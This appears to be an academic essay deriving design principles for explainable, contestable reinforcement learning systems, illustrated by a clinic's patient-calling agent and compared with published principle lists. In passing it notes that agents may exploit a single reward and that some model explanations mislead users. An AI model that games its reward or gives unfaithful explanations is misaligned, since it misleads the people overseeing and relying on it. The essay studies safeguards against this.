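Doctors cannot tell what the AI Clinician's 750 patient groups mean. The designer of the next system could respond to this fault by regrouping the patients, adding explanations, testing the doses more thoroughly or abandoning the project. To choose between these, she needs premises that the criticism does not contain.

### From a criticism to a principle

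A criticism consists of a standard, a failure to meet it, and the resulting harm. It supports a design principle only if the harm matters in the use at hand, a remedy exists, and its drawbacks do not outweigh its benefits.

The ten patients' faulty records show them as engaged every week, so nobody ever phones them. This violates the standard that the clinic should decide on true facts.

The harm matters because they are engaged a third of the time instead of two thirds. Each of them knows whether she took part, so the clinic can remedy the harm by texting everyone it does not phone, stating what the record shows and inviting corrections.

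Each corrected record adds a third of an engaged week per week, which the clinic values at 16.67 euros, and a third of a call, which costs 3.33 euros. The net gain is 13.33 euros a week. Texting about 670 patients a week at 5 cents each would cost 33.50 euros. The gain covers that cost if three of the ten patients correct their records. If all ten do, about 100 euros a week remains for answering replies.

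The clinic should therefore let patients see and contest the facts behind a decision. The same criticism would not justify sending weekly texts about a pupil's next exercise, because a mistake there does little harm. Where the law gives people a right to contest a decision, the organisation has to respect that right even if it judges that the burdens outweigh the benefits.

Now consider an argument that fails: some explanations mislead people, so the clinic should give none. The criticism is sound, but the remedy also removes the explanations that help. Let $p$ be the share of explanations that mislead, $h$ the harm that a misleading one does, and $b$ the benefit of a true one. Giving explanations is better than silence if

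$$(1-p)\,b > p\,h$$

If $p$ is 7%, roughly the rate that Mayne and colleagues found for leading language models, giving no explanation is better only if a misleading explanation does more than 13 times as much harm as a true one does good. That could be the case for a decision about a drug dose, but it is unlikely for one about a phone call.

The argument also assumes that people who get no explanation form no beliefs about the system. *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues, 2015) cites research showing that people build a mental model of a system anyway, and often act wrongly when that model is flawed. For example, a patient who gets no explanation may conclude that the clinic has given up on her.

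A better remedy is to test the explanations. If the clinic's tests catch four out of five misleading explanations without rejecting any true ones, the break-even ratio rises from 13 to about 66. The criticism therefore supports a narrower principle, that the clinic should not give explanations that have failed a test.

### The set of principles

The same reasoning leads from the main criticisms of current methods to nine principles. Each has a check that an assessor can carry out.

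| Criticism | Principle | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can read the objective off the policy, and a small change in one weight can decide who gets help | Disclose the reward function and who set it | Ask which policy would result from half and from double each weight |
| A separate explanation of a black box is sometimes wrong | Prefer a readable policy, or justify the alternative | Compare the black box with the best readable policy that the designer could find |
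| One explanation cannot answer everybody's question | Name the person and the question before choosing a method | Look for a list of people, questions and correct answers that predates the choice |
| People see strategies in saliency maps that the agent may not have | Test faithfulness by intervention | Change the facts that the explanation names, then the facts that it leaves out |
| People give high ratings to explanations that do not help them | Test explanations on users' performance | Compare people with and without the explanation on the same task |
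| An account of one action omits the later plan and can make a bad objective sound sensible | Explain goals and consequences as well as the next action | Ask whether the explanation would stay the same under a different plan or reward |
| A small error in an estimate can reverse a decision | State uncertainty that matters | Recalculate the decision at both ends of the margin of error |
| Good average results can hide repeated mistakes about a few people | Let affected people contest decisions | Plant an error in a test record and see whether its owner could find and correct it |
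| A learning system changes after its assessment | Repeat the checks after each update | Compare the dates of the tests with the log of policy versions |

Some of the premises are more secure than others. Disclosing the reward function has few drawbacks, so the disclosure principle applies almost everywhere, and *Designing Societally Beneficial Reinforcement Learning Systems* recommends a Reward Report for any real-world system. Requiring a readable policy may sacrifice no performance on a simple task but a great deal on a complex one, so the readability principle allows a justified exception.

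The principle of explaining consequences rests on the doubtful premise that methods for doing so exist. In his survey, Saulières counts 176 works that explain a whole policy and 90 that explain single actions, but only 13 that explain a sequence of actions. A designer who wants to tell patients what will probably happen over the next month will find few ready-made methods.

### How other lists compare

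The NIST report *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021) proposes four principles, developed through a public workshop and a comment period. A system should give evidence or a reason for its outputs (explanation). The intended audience should be able to understand the explanation (meaningful), and the explanation should correctly reflect how the system produced the output (explanation accuracy). The system should operate only under the conditions it was designed for and only when it is confident enough (knowledge limits).

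The principle of knowledge limits sometimes requires a system to give no answer, not just to state its uncertainty. In the report's example, a program that identifies birds should decline to name a species when given a picture of an apple or a very blurry bird. The clinic should adopt this principle too. If a new patient has no attendance record, the system should pass her to a nurse instead of guessing.

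The NIST list covers explanations but not the objective, the right to contest a decision, or changes after an update. Suppose the clinic rewards its agent when patients open an app, and truthfully tells them, "We are phoning because we expect a call to make you open the app more often." This explanation could satisfy all four principles even though the clinic is pursuing a poor goal.

Kulesza and colleagues proposed principles for systems that people correct as they use them. Their prototype, EluciDebug, sorts emails into folders, shows which words led to each choice and lets the user change how much a word counts. They want explanations to be sound (true of the model) and complete (with nothing important left out), without overwhelming the user. Users should be able to make corrections within the explanation itself and reverse them easily. The system should always act on these corrections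 and show their effects, even small ones. Participants understood EluciDebug 52% better than a traditional system and corrected its mistakes up to twice as efficiently. The comparison tested the prototype as a whole, so it doesn't show which principles led to these improvements.

These principles add a way to repair the system, whereas the table above only gives patients a way to object. Not all of them suit a clinic. Someone who corrects her email program affects only her own folders, but patients share the nurses' time, so the clinic cannot honour every request for a weekly call. It can reverse a policy change if it keeps the previous version, but it cannot undo a missed call or a wrong dose. *Leveraging explanations in interactive machine learning* (Teso, Alkan and colleagues, 2023) extends the principles to many kinds of interactive system and concludes that no general method yet satisfies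 all the principles.

Saulières lists four needs for explainable reinforcement learning: comparisons between methods, better metrics, more user studies and dedicated user interfaces. He addresses researchers rather than organisations, so he does not discuss who set the reward or how a patient can object. But the needs he lists also affect designers. Only 55 of the 238 works he counts compare their explanations with those of another method, so designers have little evidence for choosing one. The table above omits interfaces but should include them, because a nurse will not read a good explanation if she has to open three screens to find it. The clinic should therefore test explanations in the software that nurses use.

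Retzlaff, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, offer the most detailed list made for reinforcement learning. They sort the requirements by stage:

| Stage | Users | What explanations should be like |
|---|---|---|
| Development | reinforcement learning experts | comparable between versions, with a quick form and an exhaustive one |
| Learning | domain experts and reinforcement learning experts | understandable to domain experts and quick enough for fluent interaction |
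| Evaluation | domain experts and reinforcement learning experts | a summary of learned behaviour, comparable with an untrained model |
| Deployment | end-users | fast, clear, concise and unobtrusive |

This adds timing, which is mostly missing from the nine principles. A nurse who sees the policy during training can object before it affects anyone. However, the list of users doesn't include patients who get no call. The paper's running example of a forestry robot includes a bystander, but bystanders are not among the people the explanations are meant for.

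*Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) instead derives ten design principles from general requirements, such as adapting to the individual and limiting mental effort. It then shows mock-up screens for tasks such as medication safety checks, and traces each feature back to a principle. This shows that the design is consistent, but not that it helps anyone, and the paper acknowledges that neither users nor experts have evaluated the screens.

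Deriving principles from criticisms ensures that each one addresses something that has gone wrong, but it misses problems that nobody has studied. This is why there is no principle on interfaces, and other principles are probably missing too. It is easier to cover the whole subject by starting from requirements.

### When principles conflict

Phillips and colleagues leave the balance between accuracy and clarity to the context, observing that writers disagree most about the relative importance of the two. A firmer rule would forbid an explanation from stating anything false and let it omit only what would not change the reader's next step. The alert "Tornado Warning: Take Action!", which Phillips and colleagues discuss, meets this rule because nobody needs the meteorology to take shelter. Presenting a decision tree as the workings of a neural network breaks it. If no explanation is both short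 and true, the designer should simplify the policy. Kulesza and colleagues chose a simple type of classifier for EluciDebug partly because they could explain it without overwhelming users.

A readable policy may perform worse than a neural network. Before it sees the results, the organisation should decide how large a loss it would accept, measured in an outcome such as engaged weeks or deaths. Otherwise it can reject the readable policy by setting the limit just below the loss it observed. It should also check whether a slightly longer rule would remove the loss, as adding a question about distance does for the clinic.

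Rewards can also be easy to read but slow to learn from. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) notes that a simplified reward may lack the detailed feedback that an agent needs for efficient learning. The clinic's reward has this problem, since a successful call costs 2 points now and the benefit arrives a week later. One solution is to add a shaping reward that cannot change the best policy:

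$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here $\Phi$ is a score the designer gives each state. If an engaged patient scores 10 and a lapsed one 0, a call that brings a lapsed patient back immediately earns $-2 + 0.9 \times 10 = 7$ points. Over time the added terms cancel, except that every Q-value in a state falls by that state's score. For an engaged patient, both Q-values fall by 10, waiting from 66.25 to 56.25 and calling from 65.94 to 55.94, so waiting is still better. The rule is to publish the objective and the shaping reward separately, and to avoid shaping that could change the best policy.

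Phillips and colleagues warn that several explanations, put together, may expose a company's proprietary details. If the clinic's rule depends only on attendance and distance, each with two possible values, four patients with different combinations can reconstruct the whole rule by comparing their explanations. Explaining decisions to the people they affect should still take priority over keeping the rule secret. The clinic should assume that patients will learn any rule simple enough to explain, and choose a rule that works even when patients know it.

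Sometimes an organisation can reduce uncertainty only by experimenting on people. The clinic does not know whether calling engaged patients would be worthwhile, and it would need about 1,000 such calls to find out. On present estimates, each call would lose 0.31 points, or about 1.56 euros, so the experiment would cost about 1,560 euros. If the clinic pays for extra staff time, nobody would lose help they would otherwise have had. Skipping a call to a lapsed patient as an experiment loses 3.06 points, and the patient bears most of the harm. A reasonable rule is to try experiments that add help before considering any that withhold it.

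Checks are harder to repeat when an agent is updated often. A clinic that retrains its agent every week cannot recruit 136 nurses for a new test each time. It can run the intervention tests automatically at every update and repeat the test with nurses only after significant changes. If it cannot do even that, it should update less often.

Letting people contest decisions can also conflict with treating them alike, because those who complain may get more than those who do not. The clinic should correct factual errors at once, since they concern only one patient's record. If a patient objects to the priorities, the staff should consider her objection at the next review of the reward function, so that any change applies to everyone in her position.

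### Should responsibility be built into the agent?

Some researchers would put most of the effort into building an agent that behaves well in the first place, rather than into explaining its behavior, because a patient whom a system neglects gains little from a faithful account of why.

Keerthana and Gupta (2025), in *Towards Emotionally Intelligent and Responsible Reinforcement Learning*, place responsibility in the reward and in constraints. Their "responsible reinforcement learning" is meant for uses such as mental health support. The agent earns points for engagement and for actions that suit the user's emotional state, and loses points for safety violations. A separate function $C$ counts ethical or emotional costs, and the agent must keep their expected total below a limit $d$:

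$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Bigl[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)\Bigr] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Bigl[\sum_t \gamma^t C(s_t,a_t)\Bigr] \le d$$

In training, a multiplier $\lambda$ turns the constraint into a penalty that rises whenever the costs exceed the limit. The proposal is conceptual, and Keerthana and Gupta leave its validation to future simulations.

A constraint of this kind could help the clinic, where the policy that earns the most points stops phoning distant patients once they lapse. An explanation alone would not change that. If $C$ is 1 for every week in which a lapsed patient gets no call, and the limit is zero, phoning these patients becomes worthwhile once $\lambda$ passes about 0.62 points, or 3 euros.

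But someone must choose the cost function and the limit, and patients have the same interest in those choices as in the penalty for a call. Keerthana and Gupta suggest that the agent could learn the weights on engagement, emotion and safety, which would make it harder to say who decided the trade-off. Their limit applies to an expected total, so if the clinic allowed a few missed calls, a policy could stay within the limit while never phoning the same ten people. The agent would also infer emotions from cues such as tone of voice. Keerthana and Gupta expect this to make the policy easier to interpret, but a patient can dispute an attendance record far more easily than a numerical summary of her mood.

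Ghasemi and Crowley (2025), in *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning*, are sceptical of both rules and rewards. They argue that fixed rules break down in ambiguous or changing situations, and that a single reward hides conflicts between values and invites agents to exploit it. They want agents to acquire dispositions, such as honesty, that persist when incentives change. One method rewards an agent for staying close to a model of virtuous behaviour $\pi_0$:

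$$J = \mathbb{E}[R] - \lambda L$$

Here $L$ measures how far the agent's action probabilities differ from those of $\pi_0$. In earlier experiments with a simple role-playing game, agents chose the virtuous action more often as $\lambda$ increased. Ghasemi and Crowley also propose scoring different values separately and using a controller that first blocks forbidden actions, then chooses between a virtuous policy and one that maximises good outcomes. They present the controller as a conceptual framework and report no experiments with it.

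The proposed tests are useful. If the clinic raised the penalty for a call from 2 points to 8, an ordinary agent would stop phoning anyone, but one with a strong enough disposition to help people who have dropped out would carry on. Carrying on would be admirable if a manager had raised the penalty to save money at the patients' expense, but a fault if half the nurses had left and the rest had to deal with emergencies. The staff can judge the agent's behaviour only if they know what disposition it has and how strong it is.

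Dispositions therefore do not remove the need for disclosure and testing. Someone chooses $\pi_0$ and $\lambda$, and $J$ again combines values into a single number, so that one is traded against another. Ghasemi and Crowley ask whether standard reinforcement learning can avoid this. A controller that switches between policies would add another decision to explain. *Towards Artificial Virtuous Agents* (2022), which also favours training agents in virtues, calls it crucial to investigate, after training, what an agent has learned.

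*Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) finds that safe learning methods can reduce the risk of a badly specified reward but do little directly about a lack of transparency, although their uncertainty estimates help. It also considers leaving the final decision to an accountable person, but that person would need a reason for each suggestion, and many applications leave no time for human intervention. An organisation that makes decisions about people needs both constraints, which can improve an agent's behaviour, and the nine principles, which help people find out whether the constraints have worked.

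### The checklist for the clinic

Suppose the clinic has 1,000 patients and 12 nurses and uses the rule "call only the lapsed". Its checklist might look like this:

| Principle | What the clinic can show | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Disclose the reward function | 10 points per engaged week, minus 2 per call. The head nurse set both in January. The policy changes if the penalty falls below 1.64 or rises above 7.30. | Met |
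| Prefer a readable policy | One rule with one question. Nobody has checked whether calls work equally well for distant patients. | Provisional |
| Name the person and the question | A list that includes the patient who asks why she was not called | Met |
| Test faithfulness | In 100 test records, changing attendance always reversed the recommendation, and changing language never did. | Met |
| Test users' performance | No test yet. Twelve nurses are too few to detect a moderate improvement. | Not met |
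| Explain goals and consequences | "If we phone, you have about a 40% chance of being back next week, compared with 10% if we don't." | Met for lapsed patients |
| State uncertainty | Engaged patients learn that the clinic has phoned too few people like them to be sure. | Met |
| Let people contest decisions | A weekly text states what the record shows. Staff correct errors within a day. | Met |
| Repeat the checks | Automatic tests run at every update, and the log stores each version. | Met, except for the test with nurses |

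The gap on distance is more urgent, because the rule could be wasting calls on half the patients. The clinic can start to close it by using existing records to compare how often nearby and distant patients return after a call. It could run the test with nurses jointly with other clinics. Meanwhile, it can reasonably keep phoning patients, since an unnecessary call does little harm and patients can report a missed one. A hospital whose dosing system has the same gaps should not let the system recommend doses until those gaps are closed.
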